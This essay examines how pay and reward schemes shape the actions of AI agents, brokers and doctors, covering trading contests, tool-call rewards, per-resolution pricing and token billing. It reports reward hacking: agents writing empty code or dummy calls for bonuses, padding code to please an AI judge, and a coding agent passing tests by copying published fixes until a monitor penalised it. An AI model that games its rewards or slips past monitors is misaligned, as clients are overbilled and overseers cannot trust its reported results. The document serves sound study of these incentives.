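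Models trained without any cue searched on at most 4 percent of the maths problems, even though searching carried no penalty for them either. This counts against a simple version of the insurance argument. The lack of a penalty makes a difference only when a call looks at least somewhat useful.

### Trading contests between AI models

Trading offers a different test because each trade incurs a fee, which lowers the score of an agent judged by profit. If agents acted needlessly only because extra actions might prevent a failure and didn't lower their score, this agent should not over-trade.

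The start-up Nof1 ran the best-known contest, Alpha Arena, in October and November 2025. It gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures, which let traders bet on prices with borrowed money. About every two or three minutes, each model received new market data and could buy, sell, hold or close a position. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models' only goal was to maximise profit, and their instructions included the expected fees.

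The models over-traded anyway. In early test runs, they took quick, tiny gains that fees wiped out, and trading costs dominated the results. Nof1 responded by rewriting the instructions to require a target and a stopping point for each position, encourage fewer and larger bets, and allow borrowing. The models could hold a position when they had a plan. In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 held bitcoin through 443 consecutive checks over nearly 16 hours.

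An early version of the contest software caused needless action by allowing no more than three "hold" decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model used for testing, wrote in its reasoning that it could not hold a fourth time, issued a new trading plan, and then went back to holding. Like the empty code that models wrote to earn a tool bonus, the new plan served only to satisfy a rule.

The final balances, as published in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, were:

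| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −45.6% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −57.9% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −58.7% |

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62 percent, so even the results are slightly uncertain. How often the models traded doesn't explain their ranking. Nof1 found that Gemini traded the most and Grok typically the least, yet both lost about half their money.

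Later contests used newer models. In one round, eight models traded American technology shares in four two-week competitions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their capital. The best result came from Grok 4.20, which made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions.

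If each trade had been worth $1,000 and had cost 0.05 percent, or 50 cents, Grok's trades would have cost $79 and Qwen's $709, on accounts that began with $10,000. The annual cost-to-equity ratio, which regulators use, would have been about 21 percent for Grok and 184 percent for Qwen. Under these assumptions, even Grok, which traded the least, would have exceeded FINRA's guidepost of 20 percent.

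HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a six-week contest in which ten models each had $100,000 to trade in currencies, metals and a share index. DeepSeek V3.2 made more than 1,000 trades and lost 15.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 was about as active and also lost substantially. The three most profitable models, Qwen3.5 Plus, Kimi K2.5 and Seed-2.0-Lite, made between 500 and 800 trades each, and Qwen gained 9.9 percent. Grok-4.1 Fast traded least, about 200 times. The school concluded only that more trading did not guarantee better returns, and ten accounts are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

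### What the contests can show

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured how much luck contributes to such results. Six models traded 56 large American stocks in replays of three periods, for a total of 91 runs. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In the 2026 period, the gap between the best and worst model was 8.7 points. A contest that runs each model once therefore can't rank most of them. Heavy borrowing, as in Alpha Arena, would probably make luck matter more.

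Trade counts are more informative than returns. A ninefold difference between two models under the same instructions is unlikely to be due to market chance, though confirming that would take repeated runs. But a count doesn't show which trades were needless.

Wang came closer to answering that by replacing each traded stock with a random one from the same sector on the same day. The agents' choices did no better than the random ones. Twenty trading days later, the stocks they had bought were 1.01 percentage points ahead of the market and the stocks they had sold were 0.94 points ahead, so switching had gained almost nothing, and every order had a cost. A simple rule that held rising stocks for months earned 19.0 percent in 2026, while no model averaged more than 8.1 percent.

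*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger numbers. One of its two fleets had 500 to 599 agents set up by users, mostly trading with simulated money at live prices. Over seven weeks in June and July 2026, this fleet lost $217,000, of which $148,000 came from poor decisions and the rest, about a third, from fees. In a later sample, positions held for less than an hour typically lost 0.15 percent, while those held for more than a day typically gained 0.23 percent. That fits over-trading, but an agent may also close a position early because it is already losing.

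The owners' settings explained much of what these agents did. Each owner chose a trading frequency from 1 to 5. Agents that chased rising or falling prices at the highest frequency held about 11 percent of the positions but had 62 percent of the forced closures, in which the exchange ends a losing bet made with borrowed money. The same kind of agent at lower frequencies had no forced closures in 411 positions. An agent is likely to trade constantly if its owner asks it to, whatever reward was used to train the model.

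Trading also uses computing power. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 trading decisions with several models and found no measurable difference in decision quality, though one model cost $8.25 to run and another $203.61. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* that evaluations rarely examine whether an agent's decisions earn back the costs they cause.

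None of this is a clean test of outcome rewards, because nobody trained these models on trading profit. Nof1 used them as they came, with whatever habits they had from earlier training, and put the goal in the instructions. The contests show that telling a model to maximise profit and what the fees are is not enough to stop it from trading too much. Misjudgement explains that better than free insurance does, since every trade cost money. All six models in the first Alpha Arena have since been superseded, as have GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 from the Hong Kong contest. The newer models Wang tested, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, showed no more skill at choosing stocks, but they made decisions only once a week and so had little chance to over-trade.

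### How close this comes to churning

Agents rewarded only for outcomes still act needlessly, and the client may experience this much as a churned customer does. The answer is right and each call looks harmless, but the bill is higher or the wait longer than necessary. This isn't churning in the sense used here, because no reward rises with the number of actions. The agent is more like someone who leaves the lights on in an office because the employer pays for the electricity.

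Under an outcome reward, needless action can grow only as long as it does little harm to the result. When Dariani and colleagues rewarded a small model for its tool calls, it used up its budget and almost never answered. The models that Zeng and colleagues trained on outcomes made too many calls but still became far more accurate, because they lost the reward when a call prevented a correct answer.

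It also makes the cause harder to establish from outside, because surplus activity like that in Toloka's logs can look the same whether training rewarded it or just left it unpenalized. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Removing a bonus for actions helps only if there was one, while an outcome reward needs an addition, such as a penalty for each action or a judge that checks whether actions were necessary.

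The reason an agent makes needless calls matters less to a client who is billed by the call or the token. A developer might reward a model only for correct answers, without meaning to pad the bill, and the client could still pay for three times as many calls as the task needs.

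## Do charges and flat fees make agents do too little?

A charge on each tool call removed many needless calls in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. But it can remove calls the client needs if the developer sets it too high, or if the agent hasn't yet learned to use the tool well enough for a call's benefit to exceed the charge.

A flat fee can produce neglect without any charge. In the research example near the start, the client wanted three actions, and each cost the agent 0.5 to perform. Suppose she pays a flat 6, the price of three actions, however much the agent does. The agent keeps 4.5 if it does the work and 6 if it does nothing. If it does nothing, she loses 6, which is worse than the ten-action run, where she broke even.

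A flat fee affects the vendor's incentives rather than the model's training score. A company that sells an agent by monthly subscription pays for the computing for every call, so it keeps more of the fee when the model does less. The best evidence on flat fees comes from brokers and doctors, and the evidence on charges comes from training experiments.

### A model that stopped using its tools

In April 2026, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *S1-VL*, described a model that answers scientific questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. They first trained its tool use with this reward:

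R = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × efficiency

The accuracy score was 1 for a correct answer. An AI judge assessed consistency by deciding whether the reasoning supported the answer and, if the model had cropped the image, whether the last crop showed enough to answer the question. The efficiency score was 1 for zero or one call and fell with each further call.

The model stopped using tools altogether. The charge on later calls can't fully explain this, because the first call carried no charge. But making a call also meant that the judge would assess the model's crop, and answering directly avoided that risk. A call that wasn't needed to get the answer right could lower the score but not raise it.

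The researchers then changed the reward to:

R = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × consistency + 0.1 × efficiency + 0.1 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the model makes at least one call. Efficiency for n calls is now

0 if n = 0, 1 if n = 1, and ½ × [1 + cos(π(n − 1) ÷ 7)] if n is between 2 and 8

A badly formatted run scores −1. The paper also says that a wrong answer scores zero, although its formula leaves this rule out. The table assumes that the answer is correct and supported by the reasoning, and that a run without a crop is judged on its reasoning alone.

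| Correct run | First reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| No call | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One call, useful crop | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One call, irrelevant crop | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Eight calls, useful last crop | Below 1.00 | 0.90 |

With the repaired reward, training was more stable and the model kept using its tools. This training stage raised its score on HR-Bench 4K from 86.4 to 91.4, and on a Chinese test of real-world images from 73.6 to 77.7. Li and colleagues compared the model with one that had skipped this stage, not with one trained on the first reward, so these gains don't measure how the collapse affected scores.

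The repair brings back a reason to make a dummy call. An irrelevant crop earns 0.85, slightly more than the 0.80 for answering directly. A "crop" of the whole image could earn the full 1.00, because it shows everything needed to answer. Li and colleagues give one example of a correct answer that followed a crop of an irrelevant area, but they don't report how often this happened.

An earlier stage of training gave the model some protection against needless tool calls by turning examples where cropping added little into examples of answering directly. A version trained without this step called tools more often where they weren't needed, and scored 51.4 on a medical test instead of 58.4. The repaired reward seems reasonable for detailed images, where a closer look usually helps, but on questions that need no tool it has the same fault as the bonus that led Hong and colleagues' model to write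 empty code.

### Brokers paid a yearly percentage

Brokerage firms went through a similar change of incentives. In 1994 the SEC chairman asked a committee led by Daniel Tully, the head of Merrill Lynch, to study how firms paid their brokers. In *Report of the Committee on Compensation Practices*, Tully, O'Hara and colleagues (1995) observed that a broker's best advice is often to do nothing, and that a broker on commission earns nothing for giving it. Most of the committee would not have chosen a commission-only system if they had been designing the industry from scratch.

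One of the "best practices" they found was to base part of a broker's pay on the assets in a client's account, regardless of how much the client traded. They also reported that defenders of commissions warned that fees would cost more for small accounts and accounts that seldom traded.

In a fee-based account, the client typically pays a yearly percentage of her assets instead of a commission on each trade. At 1 percent, a firm collects $1,000 a year from a $100,000 account even if nobody reviews it. If an hour's review makes the client $2,000 better off, the firm's fee rises by only $20, so the firm has a weak incentive to do it. When the fee also covers trading costs, an arrangement called a wrap account, each trade may reduce the firm's profit.

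Charging such a fee to a client who seldom trades is called reverse churning (National Law Review, *SEC Settles Charges Against AIG Affiliates Mutual Fund Sales Conflicts*). NASD (2003), a regulator that later became part of FINRA, told firms they needed reasonable grounds for putting a customer in a fee-based account. It also noted concern that these accounts might encourage brokers to neglect customers, especially when the broker could trade without asking the customer first.

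In 2005 NASD fined Morgan Stanley $1.5 million over fee-based accounts and ordered it to repay more than $4.6 million to 3,549 customers. According to Global Custodian's *NASD Fines Morgan Stanley More Than $6.1 Million For Fee-Based Account Violations*, 2,062 customers had made no trades for at least two consecutive years. They paid $2.8 million in fees after the first idle year, or about $1,360 each. Another group had less than $25,000 in their accounts but paid a minimum fee of $1,000, at least 4 percent of their assets.

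An account can be idle without being neglected. Some brokers complained that regulators were faulting them for trading too little, when fee-based accounts were supposed to end gratuitous trading. They had a point, because leaving an account alone is good service if the client wants to buy shares and hold them for years. The harm in that case is that the client pays too much for the service.

Firms' failure to carry out reviews they had promised is better evidence of neglect. Raymond James's policy was to review any fee-paying account that had been inactive for 12 months. Thompson Hine's *Advisory Firm Fined $15 Million for Improper Fees on Inactive Accounts* reports that the firm allegedly failed to review more than 7,700 such accounts while collecting about $4.9 million in fees. The SEC's *In the Matter of Kovack Advisors, Inc* (2022) describes an adviser that had told clients it reviewed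 accounts at least twice a year but had done no reviews for almost two years when examiners arrived.

Raymond James left accounts unattended where it earned a fee regardless, but it also recommended early trades where it earned a commission. According to the SEC's *Raymond James Agrees to Pay $15 Million for Improperly Charging Retail Investors* (2019), the firm's brokers advised commission-paying customers to sell certain investment trusts before they matured and buy new ones, without adequately checking that this suited them. The customers paid more in commissions than if they had waited.

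Some advisers profit from switching customers from commissions to fees. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Fines One Oak Capital Rep Over Account Conversions* (2025) describes an adviser who switched more than 180 accounts, most of them belonging to elderly customers. The customers generally got no additional service, and the change brought in another $268,000, of which he kept three quarters.

Clients may struggle to win compensation for such a switch. In *Anderson v. Edward D. Jones & Co., LP* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected claims by customers whom the firm had advised to move to fee-based accounts. Regulation Best Interest did not exist when the firm gave the advice, and the customers hadn't shown that the firm controlled their accounts closely enough to owe them a similar duty under California law. The court therefore did not decide whether the advice was in their interest.

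### Doctors paid by salary or by the visit

In *Physician Reimbursement by Salary or Fee-for-Service* (1987), Gerald Hickson, William Altemeier and James Perrin randomly assigned trainee doctors at a children's clinic to earn either a salary or a fee for each visit. The figures are averages per patient over nine months.

| | Fee per visit | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Visits scheduled | 3.69 | 2.83 |
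| Visits attended | 2.70 | 2.21 |
| Visits by healthy children | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| Emergency visits | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The doctors paid by the visit missed fewer of the check-ups recommended by American paediatric guidelines than the salaried doctors did, but they also scheduled some that the guidelines didn't call for. For these children, the extra visits were probably less harmful than the missed ones.

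The blog Healthcare Economist summarises a review of four payment studies, including this one. Patients were less likely to reach the recommended number of visits when doctors received a fixed sum per patient (capitation) than when they received a fee for each service. Doctors on capitation also used fewer specialist and hospital resources.

Laboratory experiments make it easier to isolate the effect of pay. In *Distribution of monetary incentives in health insurance scheme influences acupuncture treatment choices*, 50 Korean doctors prescribed treatments under one payment system or the other. The two groups did not differ significantly until money was at stake, when the doctors on capitation prescribed fewer treatments. In *Custom-made health-care*, Keser, Montmarquette and colleagues (2020) had the same participants treat patients under both systems and found that the participants adjusted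 their care to how each patient's treatment was paid for.

Pay influences some people more than others. *Looking inside the lab*, a review of such experiments, cites a study in which financial incentives affected medical students less than other students. *Association of Specialist Physician Payment Model With Visit Frequency, Quality, and Costs* found no statistical difference in follow-up visits, quality or cost between salaried and fee-paid specialists treating chronic disease. Differences between individual doctors seemed to matter more than how they were paid.

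A salary can even encourage some kinds of care. *Physician payment methods*, another review, cites a Canadian study in which salaried doctors performed more cancer screening than those paid by fee, possibly because a salaried doctor loses no income by spending time on a test that pays badly. A charge discourages action more than a salary does, because it reduces the agent's reward each time the agent acts. Capitation and wrap fees are closer to a charge, since the provider may have to pay for additional care or trading out of a fixed sum.

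### Which actions get skipped

In most of these cases, people and agents err in the direction their pay encourages. How much they neglect depends on the consequences they face for skipping an action. In the children's clinic, the difference was 0.49 visits per patient, and healthy children accounted for 0.43 of it. A sick child's parents will usually come back and insist on being seen, but a missed check-up may have no visible effect for years.

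The first *S1-VL* reward worked in a similar way. The model lost the accuracy reward, which was half the total, if skipping a crop made its answer wrong, but lost nothing if it could still guess correctly. A charge should therefore do little to discourage actions whose absence quickly ruins the result. It is more likely to discourage checks, because most of them find nothing wrong.

### Why logs hide skipped checks

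An agent's log shows the needless calls it made but has no entry for a check it skipped. In the address-change log from the section on supervision, a clean run had six calls, two of which were reasonable checks. Without those checks, the log would look even better, because it would contain no duplicates and the cost-to-value ratio would fall from 30 to 20 percent.

Suppose the final check costs $0.20 and catches an error in one run out of 50, and each missed error costs the company $30. The check is worth making because it saves an average of $0.60 per run. But a supervisor who audited 20 runs without it would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no errors, and might conclude that the agent had become more efficient. The deletion test doesn't apply, because there is no step to delete. To measure the check's benefit, the supervisor would have to insert it and rerun the task hundreds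 of times.

Finding a missing action requires a record of what should have happened. Morgan Stanley eventually compared each customer's fee with the commissions the same trades would have generated, which made idle accounts stand out. But its reports left out every account below $50,000. Raymond James required reviews but had no system to alert its compliance staff when one was missed.

Even when a supervisor notices a gap in an agent's work, a charge may not be the cause. Zeng and colleagues found that, on hard problems, models also skip useful calls because they misjudge what they know.

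### Late charges, scaled charges and required checks

Defenders of charges reply that a developer can avoid most of this neglect by introducing the charge late. EAPO's researchers warned against penalising calls before a model has learned to use them, and the gated charge in *Translate-R1* applies only once the model can manage without the tool. A late charge would probably have helped with *S1-VL*, whose researchers traced the collapse partly to the early stage of training.

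Delaying the charge doesn't protect checks that rarely matter. If one in 50 unchecked runs fails, a group of 16 runs will contain no such failure at least 72 percent of the time. In those groups, the runs differ only in their number of calls, so even a late charge pushes the agent to drop the check.

Scaling the charge to difficulty helps with hard questions, but it can make the problem worse on easy tasks with high stakes. For example, a bank transfer is easy to send, but a mistake could cost a client her savings. Under EAPO's formula, when 14 of 16 runs succeed, a correct run that makes one call more than the minimum loses 55 percent of its reward. An extra check could raise the success rate by at most 12.5 percentage points, which is too little to make up for that loss.

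A better approach is to scale the penalty for failure to the harm. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and a check raises the chance of success from 98 to 100 percent but carries a charge of 0.05. The check raises the agent's expected reward only if the developer deducts more than 1.5 for a failure, in addition to withholding the reward for success. This approach still works only if the scorer detects the failure and enough failures occur during training for the agent to learn from them.

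A minimum duty is more reliable for checks that a developer can specify in advance. NASD considered a yearly review of fee-based accounts reasonable in ordinary circumstances. In the address job, software could keep the ticket open until the agent had read the record after its last change. The developer would exempt that read from the charge, so the agent would have no reason to avoid it.

A required check can become a dummy call, like any other rewarded action. An agent could read the record and ignore a wrong address, just as the *S1-VL* model could crop an irrelevant part of an image. The software should compare the address in the record with the one in the customer's message, not only confirm that the agent opened the record. That works for an address, but nobody can list in advance every point where a research agent should look further.

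Delaying part of the payment could help with neglect that takes time to discover. Tully and colleagues found firms that held back some of a broker's pay for several years and released it only if he kept a clean compliance record. A client could do the same with an AI vendor if errors eventually surface and the contract specifies which ones count against the vendor.

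## Can an outcome be defined well enough to pay for?

If a vendor earns money only when its agent finishes the job, needless actions raise its costs and it earns nothing when the agent does nothing. That would deal with churning and the worst neglect, but only if the client and the vendor can tell whether the agent finished the job. Companies that sell customer-service agents have had to define a finished job in writing, and developers who train agents on outcome rewards need a definition too.

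### How vendors charge for agents

Providers usually charge for language models by the token. *Token Inflation* (2026) reports prices of tens of dollars per million tokens for leading reasoning models. Companies that build agents on these models often charge by a larger unit.

Salesforce, which sells business software, has tried several ways of charging for AI agents. As Martin recounts in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, its price of $2 per conversation drew criticism, and it introduced credits that clients spend on each action. Salesforce argued that prices should depend on the work, since people pay a lawyer more than a teenager who mows the lawn. In July 2026 it added a price per resolved case. Its *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) lists 20 credits for an action and 400 for a case resolved by its Help Agent. At $500 per 100,000 credits, an action costs 10 cents and a resolved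 case costs $2.

Atlassian, another software company, began charging for most of its metered features on 3 December 2026. Atlassian's *UBP FAQs* says that an automated workflow uses a step for each action, condition, branch or loop. TechRepublic's *Atlassian Will Meter Rovo and Automation Dec. 3* reports that steps beyond the monthly allowance cost 50 cents per thousand, and that most customers pay for them automatically unless an administrator turns off extra usage. For its customer-service agent, Atlassian charges $1 per resolved case, according to its *Manage usage for AI agent resolutions*.

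Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* explains that Intercom charges 99 cents for each case its agent Fin resolves. Kira's *Zendesk AI agents*, on a competitor's blog, says Zendesk charges $1.50 for each resolution bought in advance and $2 otherwise. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI now offers some major customers a similar option for tasks such as support. Only 18.7 percent of companies used outcome pricing in early 2026, according to a survey of 830 software buyers reported in Futurum Group's *Salesforce's Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?*

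The address-change job from the section on supervision shows the difference. A clean run took six calls and the padded one took ten. Suppose each call counts as one action or step and uses 10,000 tokens at $20 per million, which gives the 20 cents per call assumed there. Leaving out subscriptions and free allowances, the client pays:

| Price | Six calls | Ten calls | Ten calls, then the customer asks for a human |
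|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | $1.20 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Salesforce, per action | $0.60 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Atlassian, per workflow step | $0.003 | $0.005 | $0.005 |
| Salesforce, per conversation | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Intercom, per resolution | $0.99 | $0.99 | $0 |
| Atlassian, per resolution | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0 |
| Zendesk, per resolution bought in advance | $1.50 | $1.50 | $0 |
| Salesforce, per resolution | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0 |

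A vendor earns 20 cents from each needless call under the token price and 10 cents under Salesforce's action price. Atlassian would need 2,000 extra steps to earn another dollar, so it has very little incentive to pad a workflow. When the vendor charges per resolution, needless calls reduce its profit. If a call costs Intercom 5 cents to run, it makes 49 cents on the padded job instead of 69.

Clients can pay a lot for this protection. eesel AI's *A complete guide to Salesforce Flex Credits in 2026* repeats Salesforce's examples, in which a simple case takes three actions and booking a field appointment takes six. Salesforce says its agent has resolved 70 percent of inquiries on the company's help site. At that rate, $2 per resolution averages $1.40 per inquiry, the price of 14 actions. A client with mostly simple cases would therefore pay less if charged per action, although the resolution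 price also covers data queries that Salesforce would otherwise charge for.

Per-action pricing is harder to budget for. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Per-action pricing is especially bad for AI agents*, Yaron Schneider argues that clients can't predict how many actions a run will take, because the software around the model retries failed calls and saves its progress without their knowledge. An outage could therefore raise the bill. He would charge for each run instead but let long or tool-heavy runs cost more, which brings back some of the incentive he wants to remove.

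### Evidence that providers pad token bills

A provider that charges by the token earns more when the count is higher, but this doesn't prove that any provider inflates the count. Most of the research shows only what a dishonest provider could do.

The simplest trick is to misreport the tokens used, which requires no change to the agent's work. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can break into tokens in several ways. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much, and a client who sees only the text couldn't prove that the report was false.

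Requiring the provider to publish each token's probability would expose the least plausible splits. Finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, but a provider can overcharge without finding it. With a simple shortcut, the researchers could overcharge for a small Llama model's output by up to 11.2 percent when the model could choose words very freely. Under tighter settings, the figure fell to 1.8 or 0.28 percent.

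Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, among prices that add up token by token, only a price based on characters removes the incentive to misreport token counts. If tokens average four characters, $20 per million tokens becomes $5 per million characters, and "Damascus" costs $0.00004 however the provider splits it. Charging by character doesn't prevent padding, because a longer answer also has more characters.

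Hidden reasoning is harder to audit, and an audit can do little if the provider controls the evidence. *Token Inflation* notes that OpenAI returned a short summary of its o1 and o3 models' reasoning but billed for all of it. The paper also shows how to defeat two proposed audits. One of them, CoIn, failed to detect an average inflation of 1,469 percent when the provider supplied reused or invented reasoning.

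A provider comes closest to churning when it makes the model actually write more. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways a provider could do this secretly, including a hidden instruction to give fuller explanations. On four open models, every method made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by less than two points. An AI judge rated 97 percent of the answers given under the hidden instruction as natural, compared with 98.5 percent of normal answers.

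Those multiples probably overstate the danger for agents. The largest was a 720-fold increase in a test that capped answers at 4,096 tokens, so the normal answers in that test must have averaged fewer than six tokens. An agent that already writes thousands of tokens per task has far less room to multiply its output.

The same researchers built an audit that clients can run. It sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with a prompt for a longer answer. The second answer should be much longer if the service is honest, but only slightly longer if it already pads its answers. In tests on normal services, the audit's false alarm rate averaged less than 2 percent. It flagged seven of 15 third-party services offering GPT models.

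Chen and colleagues say that this isn't conclusive, since they couldn't see how the services worked. Another reason for caution is that six of the seven flagged services scored exactly at the threshold. The audit may also partly detect differences between models, since it flagged none of the four services selling the older GPT-4o mini but seven of the 11 selling other models. However, such differences can't explain why it flagged only one of the two services advertising GPT-5.6 Luna, if both really served Luna.

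There is weak evidence that token pricing has affected what deployed models do. Salesforce could provide better evidence for action pricing by publishing how many actions its agents take on similar cases when clients pay per action and when they pay per resolution.

### What counts as a resolved case

Intercom counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. Sher says Intercom charges for a frustrated customer who leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes her to a person.

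Prasad Raje, a product executive at Salesforce, told Martin that the company's definition has three conditions. The customer and the agent must exchange at least two turns of messages, the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative, and she must either not ask for a human or give explicitly positive feedback at the end. Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor. Raje answered that Salesforce can't see why customers leave. Under these conditions, Salesforce would charge $2 for that customer after two turns. Salesforce's launch announcement had promised no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy", but the company can still charge for an unhappy customer who doesn't say so.

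Zendesk has changed its definition of a resolution after complaints. Under its 2024 pricing, Zendesk counted a case as resolved if the customer was silent for 72 hours and an AI model judged the agent's response relevant. In some email set-ups, silence alone was enough. In the Zendesk forum thread *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, one client wrote that although her bot hadn't changed, it was now recording about 1,300 resolutions a month, many of them false, against an allowance of 210. She expected to pay over $10,000 more a year and wanted Zendesk to count only cases that customers confirmed were resolved. In 2025 another forum user worried about paying for customers who had given up.

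Since May 2026, Zendesk has used an AI model to read the conversation after the 72 hours and judge whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Cases that fail this check no longer count against the client's allowance. Zendesk also now lists each resolution it bills for, because clients had asked what they were paying for. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* likewise requires a complete answer and approval from an AI judge.

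Satisfied customers rarely say so, which makes the forum user's proposal less fair. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's models, examines feedback from software engineers using a coding assistant. An AI judge classified 76.6 percent of their replies as neutral, 20.0 percent as negative and 3.5 percent as positive. Engineers who got what they wanted mostly went on to the next request.

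Suppose an agent handles 1,000 support cases. It solves 600, 150 customers give up silently, and 250 ask for a human. One in ten satisfied customers says so. An AI judge wrongly accepts a fifth of the silent failures and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the solved cases. At 99 cents each, the client pays:

| Rule | Cases charged | Total | Price per solved case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as success | 750 | $742.50 | $1.24 |
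| The customer must confirm | 60 | $59.40 | $0.10 |
| An AI judge decides | 600 | $594.00 | $0.99 |

The judge gives the fairest total here because its 60 mistakes happen to cancel out. But the vendor owns the judge and earns more if it is lenient. The judge also reads only the conversation, so the transcript may look perfect even if the agent promises a refund that never arrives.

That customer will probably come back, and the vendor's rules determine whether the charge stands. Intercom cancels it if she returns to the same conversation, even in a later billing period. If she replies after 24 hours, SparrowDesk, a smaller vendor, keeps its 70-cent fee and treats her message as a new conversation, so a bad answer could earn it a second fee.

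Intercom's rules also show how easily the definition of "outcome" can change. Intercom now counts an outcome when Fin completes an action the client configured. This includes handing the customer to a person, which costs the client 99 cents if the instruction is part of a particular procedure but nothing if it is a rule for the whole workspace. This moves the pricing back toward paying for actions, although Intercom charges only once per conversation and so earns nothing extra when Fin performs several.

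Other details of Intercom's pricing would make billed outcomes a bad training reward, though nothing in Sher's account suggests that Intercom trains Fin on them. Intercom earns 99 cents if Fin answers and the customer leaves, but nothing if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer leaves. An agent trained to maximise billed outcomes would therefore have a reason to guess. In sales, Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin decides that a prospect meets the client's criteria and 99 cents when it decides that the prospect doesn't, so the agent would also have a reason to decide that prospects qualify.

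### Easy cases and hard ones

A single price per resolution also makes easy cases more profitable. At 5 cents per call, a password reset that takes three calls costs the vendor 15 cents and leaves 84 cents of the 99-cent fee. A billing dispute that takes 30 calls costs $1.50, so the vendor loses 51 cents even if the agent settles it. The vendor would do better if the agent passed the dispute to a person after two calls. The client's staff would then get all the hard cases, and the client would still pay 99 cents for every reset.

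Only one of Zendesk's three tiers counts against the client's allowance, and it covers both simple and complex cases, although Zendesk says its tiers reflect the value of more complex resolutions. A client could instead negotiate separate prices for resets and disputes, but the two sides would have to agree which cases are disputes.

CX Today's *Salesforce's Outcome-Based Pricing* concludes that "the definition of the outcome becomes the entire contract", and Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts haggling over that definition. Info-Tech Research Group advises clients to keep their own records of repeat contacts and later corrections, and to compare them with the vendor's count. This seems the most useful precaution because it doesn't rely on the vendor's judge.

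### Coding agents that pass tests by shortcuts

Software looks like an easier case, since a program's tests either pass or fail. The Qwen Team trained a coding agent to repair faults in real projects and rewarded it when the tests passed. Some runs passed illegitimately, for example because the agent had found the published repair instead of working one out. The researchers then trained a version with a monitor that examined each run and reduced the reward for such shortcuts. These are the averages on three sets of repair tasks:

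| Training | Passed without a detected shortcut | Passed with a detected shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 40.22% | 28.57% | 68.79% |
| Tests and monitor | 60.53% | 0.56% | 61.09% |

A client who paid for every repair that passed would pay more for the first agent, although it did about a third less legitimate work. The result may overstate how well the monitor works, because the researchers measured shortcuts with the same kind of monitoring that they had trained against, and the second agent could have learned shortcuts that this monitoring misses. However, they had another AI model look for new shortcuts during training and added the ones that recurred to the monitoring.

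Tests can also reject good work. *The Verification Horizon* describes tests that checked something unrelated to the request, or that required a spelling mistake from the original program. An agent paid only for passing such a test would get nothing for a correct repair that failed it. Tasks with such tests were unusually common among those that no run solved, so a low success rate can reflect badly defined outcomes as well as a weak agent.

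The Qwen Team graded web pages with an AI judge that used a checklist of about 26 items per task. This reward was supposed to measure the result, but when the judge saw only code and screenshots, agents learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. Agents trained with a judge that had software click through the finished page did not pad their code this way, and they scored higher.

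The checklist judge ranked eight models much as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34 to 41 percent of individual head-to-head comparisons. A judge like that could help a client choose between vendors, but would be a poor basis for deciding whether to pay for a particular page.

The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward stays reliable as agents improve. It says a good check must be cheap, true to what the user wants and hard to game, but that most checks meet only two of these criteria. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to game but cover little of what the user wants. AI judges are cheap and cover more, but agents learn to exploit them. Human experts are too expensive to use at scale.

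### Which outcomes someone can check cheaply and soon

| Job | Possible check | When the client knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of address | Compare the record with the customer's message | At once | Unwanted changes elsewhere |
| Software repair | Run tests and inspect the run | Minutes | Shortcuts and incomplete tests |
| Web page | Operate the page and have someone judge it | Minutes to hours | Differences in taste |
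| Answer to a support question | Wait, then ask the customer | Days | Customers who don't reply |
| Patent search | Have an expert repeat part of the search | Weeks, or years if a missed patent surfaces | Cost |
| Investment advice | Compare returns with the market | Decades or longer | Luck |

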